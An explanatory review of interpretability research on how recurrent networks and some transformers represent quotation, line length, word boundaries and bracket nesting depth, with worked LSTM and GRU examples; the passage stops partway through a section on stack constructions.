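# Do Recurrent Networks Represent Quotation, Syntax and Discourse in Simple Activation Patterns?

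## What the question asks, and how recurrent networks store information

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time, usually a word or a character. After each element it updates its state, a fixed-length list of numbers that is all it retains of the text so far. In the mid-2010s these networks were the usual choice for machine translation, speech recognition and text prediction. Their builders could print out every number in the state but had little idea what most of the numbers stood for. One exception was a number that switched on inside quotation marks, which Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) reported in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. A year later Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016) introduced LSTMVis, a tool for inspecting such states, in *Visual Analysis of Hidden State Dynamics in Recurrent Neural Networks*. They noted that recurrent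 networks could in some cases match quotes or count parentheses, but that it was unclear whether such networks "naturally discover aspects of language such as phrases, grammar, or topics".

That sentence raises the questions of whether a network represents phrases at all and, if it does, whether that representation is as easy to find as the one for quotation marks. It is quite possible for a network to handle grammar well while the relevant information is spread across hundreds of numbers.

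The question became less urgent for some years because transformers displaced recurrent networks. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention to access earlier words directly, so it does not have to compress them into a state. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, credit state-space models with bringing recurrence back. These models, of which Mamba is the best known, use recurrent layers whose update is linear in the previous state, and they avoid much of the computation that attention requires. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, examine three generations of Mamba and Nemotron 3.5, an NVIDIA model that mixes Mamba layers with attention. All of these models carry a recurrent state from word to word, so it again matters in practice what that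 state contains.

### Predicting the next word

Most of the networks in this literature are language models. At step $t$ the model has processed the words $w_1, \dots, w_t$ and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one:

$$p(w_{t+1} \mid w_1, \dots, w_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t + b)$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, the vector the network passes forward, and $W$ and $b$ are learned weights. The product $W h_t$ gives each candidate a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts the weights so that the word that came next gets a higher probability. A character-level model predicts characters instead of words, so it has a short list of candidates. Karpathy and colleagues needed 87 for *War and Peace* and 101 for the source code of the Linux kernel.

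Nobody labels phrases or quotations for the network during this training. Any representation of them is a by-product, and it is useful only so far as it improves the predictions. Keeping track of quotation helps because a closing mark is likely only after an opening one. Keeping track of grammatical number also helps, since a plural subject makes a plural verb more likely.

The scores are weighted sums of the numbers in $h_t$, so any information that affects the next word must be available to weighted sums at that step. Information that matters only twenty words later can be stored in the state in any form that later updates can decode.

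### The state and its gates

In the plainest recurrent network the update is

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

where $x_t$ is a vector standing for the current word or character, $W$ and $U$ are weight matrices that stay the same at every step, and tanh squashes each number into the range from −1 to 1. Each coordinate of the state is a unit (much of the literature writes "cell" or "neuron"). Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, point out that this update replaces the whole content of every unit at every step. To hold a value for fifty characters, the network has to recompute it fifty times. Training runs into a related difficulty: the error signal that travels back through the steps usually shrinks towards nothing on the way, which makes long-range dependencies hard to learn.

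The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber published in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state $c_t$. With the weight matrices written out separately, the common version is

$$i = \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \qquad f = \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)$$

$$o = \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \qquad g = \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g \qquad h_t = o \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

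The function $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the candidate content $g$ enters each cell. The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the cell's old value survives, with 1 keeping all of it and 0 erasing it. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the cell's value passes into the hidden state, and so affects the prediction. A cell can therefore store information that is irrelevant now but may become relevant later, as *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains.

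Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) recount in *LSTM* that the original LSTM had no forget gate, and that later researchers added one so that the network could reset its own state. They compared the standard design with eight variants over 5,400 training runs and found that its most critical components were the forget gate and the output activation (the tanh applied to $c_t$). To preserve a stored value over a hundred characters, the forget gate must stay very close to 1. At 0.999, about 90 per cent of the value is left, but at 0.9 it shrinks to about 0.00003 of its original size.

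Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed a simpler design, the gated recurrent unit or GRU. In the notation of Chung and colleagues, who leave out the bias terms, it is

$$z = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1}) \qquad r = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1})$$

$$\tilde h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U(r \odot h_{t-1})) \qquad h_t = (1 - z) \odot h_{t-1} + z \odot \tilde h_t$$

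The update gate $z$ blends the old state with the candidate $\tilde h_t$. The reset gate $r$ sets how much of the old state goes into the candidate; when it is near zero, the unit behaves as though the current symbol were the first of the sequence. Papers differ in whether $z$ multiplies the old state or the candidate. In the original version by Cho and colleagues, $z$ multiplies the old state and $1 - z$ multiplies the candidate.

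A GRU has no separate cell state and no output gate, so its whole content is visible at every step. Csordás and colleagues chose GRUs partly because there is only one state to intervene on. With an LSTM, an investigator has to specify whether the cell state or the hidden state is under study, and papers do not always use the terms precisely. Strobelt and colleagues call both vectors "hidden states", but note that the cell states were easier to work with.

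Gates act on each coordinate separately, so a gate can hold one unit fixed for many steps while its neighbours change. This makes it easy for training to dedicate a single unit to a feature. But the matrices that compute the gates and the candidates mix all the units of the hidden state at each step, and they can use a weighted sum of many units as easily as one unit alone. The architecture therefore allows a feature to be stored in one unit or spread across many, and the equations do not determine which of these training produces.

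### What counts as simple

Simplicity here comes in degrees. In the simplest case, one unit carries the feature, and its value can be read from a single coordinate $h_j$. The next simplest features need a few identifiable units. Other features lie along a linear direction, which means that the weighted sum $v \cdot h$ gives the feature's value for some fixed weight vector $v$, however many units take part. A feature in a small linear subspace needs a handful of such sums. It is reasonable to call all of these simple activation patterns, but not non-linear codes, in which no fixed direction or subspace isolates the feature.

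A hypothetical network with two units shows why the list should include directions. The network marks whether the current word is inside a noun phrase along the direction (0.6, 0.8). It marks an unrelated feature, with larger values, along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). This gives four possible states.

| Inside a noun phrase | Unrelated feature | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | 0.6 × unit 1 + 0.8 × unit 2 |
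|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | high | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| yes | low | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| no | high | 0.25 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| no | low | −0.55 | 0.10 | −0.25 |

The last column gives the phrase feature without error, but no threshold on either unit alone separates "yes" from "no". The sign of each unit depends only on the unrelated feature, so a person who plotted the units one by one would conclude that they had nothing to do with phrases. The code is distributed across the two units, and it is also linear.

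Trained networks spread information across units. In *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that almost every unit changes with each input word and that a single unit may respond strongly to a set of words. In an LSTM with 200 units per layer, units 48 and 123 both responded to verbs such as "buy" and "sell", with opposite signs. Strobelt and colleagues found that in text models single units with a clear meaning were rare outside quotes, brackets and commas. If only single units counted as simple patterns, the answer for most of language would probably be no, and that answer would not be very informative.

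A feature is coded non-linearly if, for example, it is present when two units have the same sign and absent when their signs differ. If each unit is either 0.5 or −0.5, any weighted sum of the two averages zero in both cases, so no direction separates the cases, even though the rule is simple. Csordás and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that networks encode some concepts linearly, from a strong claim, that they encode all concepts linearly. They accept the weak claim. Their evidence against the strong claim comes from small GRUs that mark an item's place in a sequence by the magnitude of the activations.

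### Lower-level and higher-level features

Features differ in what the network must do to compute them, as well as in how it might store them. Some depend on the current symbol and little or nothing else, such as whether a character is a vowel, whether a word has just ended, or how far along the line the text is. Word class is often this simple too, since most prepositions can be recognised on sight, and Ming and colleagues found groups of units that responded to prepositions.

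Phrases, agreement, nesting, reference and coherence are harder to track. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", even though the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and no character marks "keys" as the subject. To work out whom "she" refers to, a reader may have to go back several sentences and use knowledge about the people in them. Coherence, meaning whether the parts of a passage make sense together, has no marker.

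Quotation falls between these groups. It is long-range, since a quoted passage can run for hundreds of characters, and the text in the middle may not show that it is a quotation. But visible characters open and close it, and a network needs only one bit of memory to track it. Karpathy and colleagues class quotes, brackets and line lengths together as "high-level patterns", although a counter that resets at each newline would be enough to track line length. Finding a unit that tracks quotation is therefore only weak evidence that a network also has one that tracks subjects.

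### Four kinds of evidence

Visualisation means plotting activations against the text and looking for a pattern. In LSTMVis, the user marks a stretch of text and sets an activation threshold. The tool lists the units that stay above the threshold throughout that stretch, then searches for other stretches where the same units exceed it.

A probe is a classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a feature from recorded activations, while the network stays fixed. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process*, call it a diagnostic classifier. They used a linear one so that it would read out information and not perform complex computations of its own. Researchers must specify a definite target for each step. In the expression 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7), for instance, a network that works bracket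 by bracket should hold −1 after the 3, whereas one that keeps a running total should hold 6. Researchers can use a probe to test for either number. A probe can also detect a feature that several units share. For example, a linear probe trained on the four states in the table would learn weights in the ratio 3 to 4, which is the direction (0.6, 0.8).

Ablation means removing a unit or a direction and measuring what the network can no longer do. To remove a direction $v$ of length one, the experimenter replaces $h$ with $h - (v \cdot h)v$. In the table, this turns the first and third states into the same vector, (0.40, −0.30), which removes the phrase feature and leaves the unrelated one unchanged. Wang and Reid remove up to ten directions at once and count how many previously correct answers remain correct. They also remove random directions to check whether the damage depends on which directions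 are removed.

An interchange intervention replaces part of a network's state with the value that part takes on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that some location in the network holds the sum of the first two. The experimenter runs the network on 1, 2, 3 but overwrites that location with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. Many papers call this activation patching, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes treating the two terms as synonyms.

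The prediction depends on choosing the right part of the state. In the two-unit example, moving the component along (0.6, 0.8) from the third state into the first gives (0.25, −0.50), which changes the answer from "yes" to "no". Moving only unit 1 gives (0.25, −0.10), whose weighted sum, 0.07, corresponds to neither answer.

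## Quotation marks and line length

Karpathy and colleagues found the quotation unit as part of a larger comparison of plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs, each with one to three layers. They trained the networks on two files. One was *War and Peace*, about 3.3 million characters of almost plain English prose. The other was the source code of the Linux kernel, about 6.2 million characters of C, in which brackets, comments and indentation follow strict rules. They then took the best LSTM for each file, coloured passages by the value of tanh(c) in one unit at a time, blue for +1 and red for −1, and looked for units whose colours matched a recognisable feature of the text.

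"Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks" describes several units with simple activation patterns. Its copy of *War and Peace* has a line break roughly every 70 characters, and one unit tracked the position within each line. Its activation started high and fell slightly with every character until the next line break. Another unit was on inside quotations and off outside them. In source code, some units switched on inside strings and comments, or inside the parentheses after "if", and one grew more active as the code became more deeply indented.

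In his May 2015 blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy wrote that one unit "gradually tuned itself during training" into a quotation detector. In his samples from a *War and Peace* model, quotation marks appear after 300 training iterations, when the words between them are still gibberish. Proper spelling appears only at around 2,000 iterations.

The quotation unit in the paper stays on through a passage of about 230 characters. During training, Karpathy and colleagues cut off the error signal after 100 steps, so it could not directly link a closing mark to an opening mark further back than that. They suggest that such units form on short quotations and then carry over to longer ones. This is plausible because a gate's equations contain no step count, so nothing in them would make a unit that can hold its value for 90 characters drop it at 100.

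A unit could track quotation without affecting the output, so Karpathy and colleagues checked whether predictions improved in the places where such units would help. They compared the recurrent networks with a 20-gram model, which estimates the next character from counts of what followed the previous 20 and has no access to anything earlier. They measured cross-entropy, the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the character that came next, so lower is better. On *War and Peace* the best recurrent network, a three-layer GRU, scored 1.077 and the 20-gram model scored 1.195, although the 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes. The best LSTM, the kind of network whose units they plotted, scored 1.082.

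That gap is weak evidence for long memory. The n-gram model reached 1.194 on *War and Peace* with only seven characters of context, and longer contexts did not improve it, so a recurrent network could beat it just by making better use of the last few characters. Karpathy and colleagues also call the overall scores weak evidence, and they add that the n-gram model's smoothing method was designed for words. Their breakdown by character is more convincing. The LSTM had a distinct advantage on line breaks in *War and Peace*, and they report that it was also significantly better on closing brackets and quotation marks, whose opening marks may be much earlier in the text.

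### A quotation toggle in one unit

Karpathy and colleagues call it a simple exercise to write down weights for a unit that tracks quotation. Doing so shows how precise the gates have to be.

Quotations are harder to track when the same character opens and closes them, as in Karpathy's samples. If the two marks differed, the network could always write +1 at an opening mark and −1 at a closing mark. When they are the same, the right value to write depends on the value already stored, because the feature is whether the number of marks so far is odd or even.

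Let $q_t$ be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise. Let the cell value be −1 outside quotations and +1 inside, with the output gate fully open. Then these weights are enough:

$$i = \sigma(-a + 2a q_t) \qquad f = \sigma(a - 2a q_t) \qquad g = \tanh(-5 h_{t-1})$$

The number $a$ is the size of a gate's pre-activation, the weighted sum that goes into $\sigma$. It determines how fully the gates open and shut.

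Suppose the text is outside a quotation, so that $c = -1$ and $h = \tanh(-1) = -0.76$. When a quotation mark arrives, the forget gate closes and erases the old value, the input gate opens, and the candidate is $\tanh(3.8) = 0.999$, so the cell now holds almost +1. On ordinary characters, the forget gate stays open and the input gate stays closed, so the value persists. At the closing mark, $h$ is 0.76, the candidate is −0.999, and the cell returns to almost −1. The factor of 5 keeps the stored value close to ±1. With a factor of 1, the value stored at the closing mark would be only −0.64, and the value stored at each later mark would be closer to zero.

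How long the value lasts depends on $a$. Starting from +1, the cell holds the following values after a run of ordinary characters.

| Pre-activation $a$ | Forget gate | After 100 characters | After 230 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.00 |
| 8 | 0.9997 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The stored value decays for two reasons. At $a = 6$ the forget gate keeps 0.9975 of the value at each step, which on its own would leave 0.57 after 230 characters. The input gate is also slightly open, and the candidate always has the opposite sign to the stored value, so every ordinary character pushes the cell a little towards zero. Together, these effects reduce the value to 0.16.

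At 0.16 the sign is still right, but the closing mark would then write only −0.67. The unit must also hold its outside value through narration, which in a novel can easily run for a thousand characters between speeches. By then a unit with $a = 6$ would hold practically nothing, so the next opening mark would have nothing to invert. The same unit looks adequate within the 100-step training window. A unit that tracks 230 characters cleanly must therefore either have firmer gates than the window requires or get help from other units, which in a real network also feed its gates and its candidate.

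Karpathy and colleagues plotted how often each gate was nearly open or nearly shut. They found several units whose forget gate was almost always above 0.9, which they describe as nearly perfect integrators. But a gate at 0.9 (a pre-activation of about 2.2) is far too leaky to carry information across a quotation. The plot shows that long memory was available in these networks, but it can't be used to identify the units that could keep track of a quotation.

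The toggle also shows that a network can compute a feature in a complex way but store it simply. No weighted sum of past characters gives whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd or even, so the update has to be non-linear. But the network stores the result in a single coordinate, so any later weighted sum can recover it.

### How good a detector is the unit?

Karpathy and colleagues chose their examples by eye. They did not set the quotation unit to zero to see whether the network stopped closing its quotations, and they did not count how often the unit was on outside a quotation or off inside one. In the blog post, Karpathy estimated that about 5 per cent of units had an interpretable pattern, but he did not describe a criterion. He called some of his conclusions about individual units "slightly hand-wavy", because the hidden state is large and mostly distributed.

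Both omissions matter. Training may have produced several units that all track quotation, in which case removing the one in the picture would change very little. A short coloured passage is also a poor guide to the error rate. Many novels open each new paragraph of a long speech with a quotation mark but close only the last one, so a unit that simply switched state at every mark would be wrong until something corrected it. One well-chosen passage would not show how the real unit handles this convention.

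In *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation*, Bau, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) looked for a similar unit in LSTM models that translate English into five languages, with three models for each language. In each model, they found the single unit that best predicted whether a word was inside parentheses, quotation marks or brackets. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of flagged words that are inside such marks with the share of enclosed words that the unit flags. The best unit scored between 0.54 and 0.76 in 13 of the 15 models. In the other two it scored 0.37 and 0.38, hardly better than the runner-up.

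One unit usually stands out, but it is a much rougher detector than the coloured passages suggest. With a score of 0.76, roughly a quarter of the words it flags are outside quotations and parentheses, if false alarms and misses are about equally common. The score may somewhat understate how well these units work, since a unit that tracked only parentheses would be penalised for every quotation it missed. Predicting the closing mark is also less useful for a translation encoder than for a language model.

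Bau and colleagues also found units similar to the line-length counter. In an English–Spanish model, the word's position in the sentence accounted for 92 per cent of the variance of one unit and 88 per cent of another. They did run an ablation, though on groups of units. Zeroing the 50 units (of 500) that correlated best with units in other models lowered BLEU, a standard score for translation quality, by 15 to 20 points, while zeroing the 50 lowest-ranked lowered it by 2 or 3. The top group contained position units, and in most models the parenthesis unit also ranked high. This makes it more likely that such units matter, but it does not show how much any one of them contributes.

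Quotation may also be an unusually favourable case, since it was one of the few features of text for which Strobelt and colleagues found readable single units. Sets of units did separate noun phrases from verb phrases. Readable single units were similarly rare for biological sequences. But in an LSTM trained on about 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single units were often easy to interpret. A unit would switch on at the start of a familiar progression and stay on until it resolved, however long that took. The type of network was the same, and Strobelt and colleagues attribute the difference to the more regular long-term structure of the music.

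### A unit for the ends of words

If single units simply corresponded to low-level features, the clearest unit should be one for word boundaries. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez (2018), in *Indicatements that character language models learn English morpho-syntactic units and regularities*, looked for such a unit in a 256-unit character-level LSTM that they trained on 7 million characters of Wikipedia. For each unit, they collected the five places in the text where it was most active. They could recognise a pattern by eye in about 40 units, or 16 per cent, which is three times Karpathy's estimate. The two studies had no shared criterion for recognising a pattern, so comparing these figures is a poor way to judge which network was easier to read.

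One of the 40 units tended to peak at the ends of words. It also peaked inside words, after "it" in "its" and after "according" in "accordingly". Kementchedjhieva and Lopez conclude that the unit more probably marks the end of a familiar string of letters than predicts a space. Across the whole training set, its correlation with the probability that the network gave to a following space was only 0.08, and it did not peak at a closing bracket, after which a space is very likely.

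They then trained a second network to find the boundaries between morphemes, the meaningful parts of words, from the first network's frozen state. It scored an F1 of 90.9 (out of 100) at the actual ends of words, 68.9 on boundaries where a word could have ended, such as "drink+ing", and only 27.6 on boundaries where no word could have ended, such as "dis+like". These scores are consistent with the idea that the first network used what it had learned about words to find morphemes. They do not show that the information lay in one unit or along one direction, because the second network was an LSTM and could have computed some of it.

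The word unit is less clear-cut than the quotation unit, even though it needs almost no memory, because where a word can end depends on the vocabulary. For example, "it" can be a whole word or the start of "its". A quotation lasts longer, but a single character marks where it begins and ends.

### Counting characters in a transformer

Transformers carry no recurrent state, so they offer a test of whether such codes depend on recurrence. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words), with no indication of how many letters each contains. Even so, by the third line it put the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

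They first tested whether the model represents the number of characters since the last line break linearly. They fitted a linear regression to the residual stream (the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer for each token) after the second layer, and it predicted this count with an R² of 0.985. But the average vectors for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95 per cent of their variance. A linear probe will score well on a curve that keeps rising in one direction, even if it winds around in the others.

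Gurnee and colleagues then removed the subspace containing the curve, which raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt that had reached 42 characters, they also replaced the average vector for that count with the average for another count. The model's line-break prediction changed accordingly, even when they altered only the six dimensions. This is stronger evidence than anyone has for the line-length unit in the LSTM.

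They give two reasons why a single dimension would not work. First, to keep 150 counts distinguishable along a ray, the model would need either very large values at the far end or very small steps between neighbours, and transformers rescale their vectors in a way that penalises large values. Second, the model must detect when the count is nearly equal to the line width, which differs from text to text. If each is a single number, a linear comparison amounts to multiplying them, and the product keeps growing as the count does. With a curve, an attention head can rotate the counts so that each one lines up with a width slightly larger than itself, which makes the match strongest just before the end of the line.

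The LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues had a much easier task. Every line in its training text was about 70 characters long, so it didn't need to compare its position with a varying line length, and a value that falls until it crosses a fixed threshold would be enough. The difference between one unit and a six-dimensional curve may therefore be due as much to how the text was wrapped as to the architecture.

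The curve is still a fairly simple pattern, since a small linear subspace contains it. But a search for one unit or one direction would miss how the curve works. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first, when they used one-dimensional regression probes.

### Closing a string in a sparse transformer

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero, up to 999 in every 1,000. Each neuron in such a model can read from and write to only a few places, which makes it hard to spread a concept over many neurons. For each of 20 small tasks, they searched for the smallest part of the model that could still do it.

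One task was to close a string with the right quotation mark, single or double. The part of the model that does this has 12 nodes (neurons and individual channels) and 9 connections. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening mark, and a second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. When the string is due to end, an attention head ten layers later uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and copies the second from that position. The model still did the task with every other node frozen at its average value, and deleting these nodes from the full model made its performance collapse.

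The circuit's feature differs from the LSTM's. The circuit determines which quotation mark to use, in a task where a string is already open. It also needs no recurrent memory, because information about the type of mark stays at the position of the opening mark until attention retrieves it.

Gao and colleagues found that circuits in ordinary (dense) transformers were about 16 times larger than those in sparse transformers with the same prediction loss. They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with linear maps between the two. On a prompt that opened with a double quotation mark, they changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to its single-mark value and mapped the change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing with a single mark rose steeply. So a particular direction in the dense model affects the type of quotation mark, though it need not correspond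 to any one channel.

### Recurrence, training or the feature itself

Recurrence encourages a network to use single units, since a gate can hold one coordinate steady for 200 characters. But recurrence isn't sufficient, because Strobelt and colleagues found readable units for little besides punctuation. It isn't necessary either, since the sparse transformers have quotation-mark neurons that are at least as clean.

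Training affects how many of a model's weights are interpretable. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed weights one at a time, had a language model write a short rule for where in the text each removal mattered, and counted a weight as interpretable if its rule held up on new text. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15 per cent of the non-zero weights passed. In a cleaner comparison of two models with the same architecture and training stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. These are percentages of weights, so they do not translate directly into numbers of readable units.

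Sparse training is not required either. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that rescaling one neuron changed a model's top answer from a state's capital to the state itself in most examples. The researchers found this neuron among the model's own units, without first learning a separate dictionary of features.

The remaining explanation is the feature being represented, which seems to account for most of the differences here. Text is either inside a quotation or not, and visible marks show where this changes. Networks of quite different kinds represent it in one unit, or nearly one. A character count takes many values, and the model that had to compare it with a changing line width represented it as a curve. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. A direct test would be to train the LSTM of Karpathy and colleagues on *War and Peace* wrapped at many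 different widths and see whether the line-length unit still appears.

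## Brackets and nesting depth

Tracking quotation takes one bit of memory, but brackets can contain other brackets, so a network that closes them correctly must store more. With one type of bracket, a counter is enough. It goes up by one at every opening bracket and down by one at every closing bracket, and a bracket can close whenever the count is above zero. With several types, the network must also track which type to close next. That takes a stack, a list in which each opening bracket adds an entry to the end and each closing bracket removes the last entry.

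The string `( [ ] ( ) )` shows the difference.

| Symbol read | Depth | Stack of open brackets | What may close next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `[` | 2 | `( [` | `]` |
| `]` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `(` | 2 | `( (` | `)` |
| `)` | 1 | `(` | `)` |
| `)` | 0 | empty | nothing |

The depth is 2 after both the second and fourth symbols, but the closing bracket allowed next is different. Separate counters for round and square brackets would distinguish these two cases, but not `( [` and `[ (`, which have the same counts and need different closing brackets.

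Computer scientists call sets of correctly nested strings of brackets Dyck languages. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket and Dyck-2 has two. They make good test material because a researcher can compute the correct depth and stack at every step.

### Counting in the cell state

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition*, showed that an LSTM can count without limit at finite precision and a GRU cannot, because their update equations differ. In an LSTM cell, $c_t = f \odot c_{t-1} + i \odot g$. If the forget and input gates are both 1, and the candidate $g$ is +1 at an opening bracket and −1 at a closing one, the cell value goes up or down by exactly one. On any other symbol, the input gate is 0 and the count doesn't change. Nothing in the equation limits how large $c_t$ can grow. The required gate and candidate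 values are at the ends of their ranges, so large weights can produce them without fine adjustment.

A GRU unit takes a weighted average of its old value and a candidate between −1 and 1, so the result also stays between −1 and 1. The unit keeps all of its old value only if the candidate's weight is 0, and then it adds nothing. A GRU can still count in small steps up to some limit, but only by holding its gates at precise intermediate values.

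"Without limit" assumes arithmetic in which numbers have a fixed number of binary places after the point but can be as large as necessary. In ordinary 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 has no effect once the count reaches 16,777,216. No text nests that deeply, so the practical difference is that an LSTM has an easy way to count that a GRU lacks.

Nesting depth is easy to read only in the LSTM's cell state. The hidden state receives $\tanh(c)$, where $c$ is the count in the cell state. This value is 0.76 at a count of 1, 0.96 at 2 and 0.995 at 3, so depths of 5 and 50 look practically the same. The hidden state still shows clearly whether the count is zero, which is all the prediction requires when there is one type of bracket.

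Weiss and colleagues trained ten-unit LSTM and GRU networks to recognise strings of $n$ a's followed by $n$ b's, equivalent to $n$ opening brackets followed by $n$ closing ones, with $n$ up to 100. They plotted the activations on 1,000 a's followed by 1,000 b's. In the LSTM, particular units clearly served as counters. For strings of a's, b's and c's in equal numbers, two counting units stood out. In the GRU, some units seemed to count over a limited range and then became erratic, and the plots for the three-letter strings were even harder to interpret. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to $n = 256$, while the GRU began accepting strings with one extra b above $n = 38$, well within its training range.

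The LSTM's counter is not exact either. Its gates never quite reach 0 or 1, so the steps up and down differ slightly. Weiss and colleagues give the example of a cell that rises by 0.99 for each a and falls by 0.98 for each b. After 100 a's it would hold 99, and after the next 100 b's it would hold 1 instead of 0, so the network would predict one more b. The trained LSTM made this mistake at counts above 256.

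In strings of this kind, the depth rises once and falls once. In *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting*, Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues (2019) tested whether LSTMs could also count when the depth rises and falls any number of times. They trained three-unit networks on Dyck-1 strings of up to 50 symbols. On strings of 52 to 100 symbols, all ten LSTMs scored at least 99.98 per cent, and the median GRU score was 84 per cent. An LSTM with a single unit could also learn the task.

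They then used six types of bracket. Each type had to balance, but different types could cross, so `( [ ) ]` was correct. This task requires six counters and no stack. In the eight-unit LSTM they plotted, six cell values closely followed the six depths. This representation is as simple as the quotation unit, except that each cell stores a number instead of a bit. The indentation unit that Karpathy and colleagues found in source code may be the same kind of counter.

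The drift becomes clear on longer strings. In *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022) trained ten single-unit LSTMs on strings of up to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 1,000. None got any string right. On average, the first mistake came at about symbol 917, compared with 473 for GRUs. In a cursory inspection, they found only a few networks in which any gate or candidate had reached the end of its range. In *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences* (2023), the same researchers worked out exactly which weights let a one-unit linear network count, and found that standard training generally does not find them.

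A small network has few units available for counting nesting depth. *On Evaluating the Generalization of LSTM Models in Formal Languages* (2018) reports that when an LSTM had more units than the task required, several of them shared the counting. Strobelt and colleagues got results consistent with this from a two-layer LSTM with 300 units per layer. They trained it on strings of parentheses and digits, with at most four levels of nesting, where each digit had to match the current level. The cell states changed mostly at parentheses. When the researchers selected a stretch at level four in LSTMVis, several units stayed above the activation threshold throughout, and a search for other stretches where the same units were above it found more level-four stretches of various lengths.

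Nesting depth was visible in individual units, but more than one unit tracked it. The search checks only whether a unit's activation is above the threshold, so it would return both a unit whose activation rises with depth and a unit that responds only to level four. The digits also indicate the level, so some of these units may have responded to the digit 4 as well as to the brackets. Strobelt and colleagues offered the experiment as a proof of concept for their tool and did not remove any of the units.

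### A stack in six units

An unlimited stack needs unlimited memory, which a state of fixed size and precision doesn't have. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues therefore set a maximum nesting depth $m$ in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020). They point out that clauses nested in the middle of other clauses rarely go more than three levels deep in natural language.

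The obvious solution gives every possible stack its own unit. With two types of bracket and a maximum depth of three, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, which is manageable. With 100,000 types, about the size of a large vocabulary, the same approach needs around $10^{15}$ units. Hewitt and colleagues proved that an LSTM can do it with

$$3m\lceil \log_2 k \rceil - m$$

units, where $k$ is the number of types and the half-brackets mean rounding up. That comes to 6 units in the small case and 150 in the large one. A plain recurrent network needs twice as many. They also proved that no method can do substantially better: the network must distinguish all $k^m$ full stacks, so the memory it needs grows at least in proportion to $m \log k$.

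The construction divides the cell state into $m$ slots, one for each nesting level. With two bracket types, each slot has two units, set to 1 0 for a round bracket, 0 1 for a square one and 0 0 when the slot is empty. At an opening bracket, the candidate contains the bracket's code in every slot, but the input gate opens only at the first empty one. At a closing bracket, the forget gate erases the last filled slot. The output gate passes only the last filled slot into the hidden state, which the gates use to select where to write or erase next. The same string now produces these states, with 1 for a unit that is on.

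| Symbol read | Cell state, levels 1 to 3 | Hidden state, levels 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | 10 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `[` | 10 01 00 | 00 01 00 |
| `]` | 10 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `(` | 10 10 00 | 00 10 00 |
| `)` | 10 00 00 | 10 00 00 |
| `)` | 00 00 00 | 00 00 00 |

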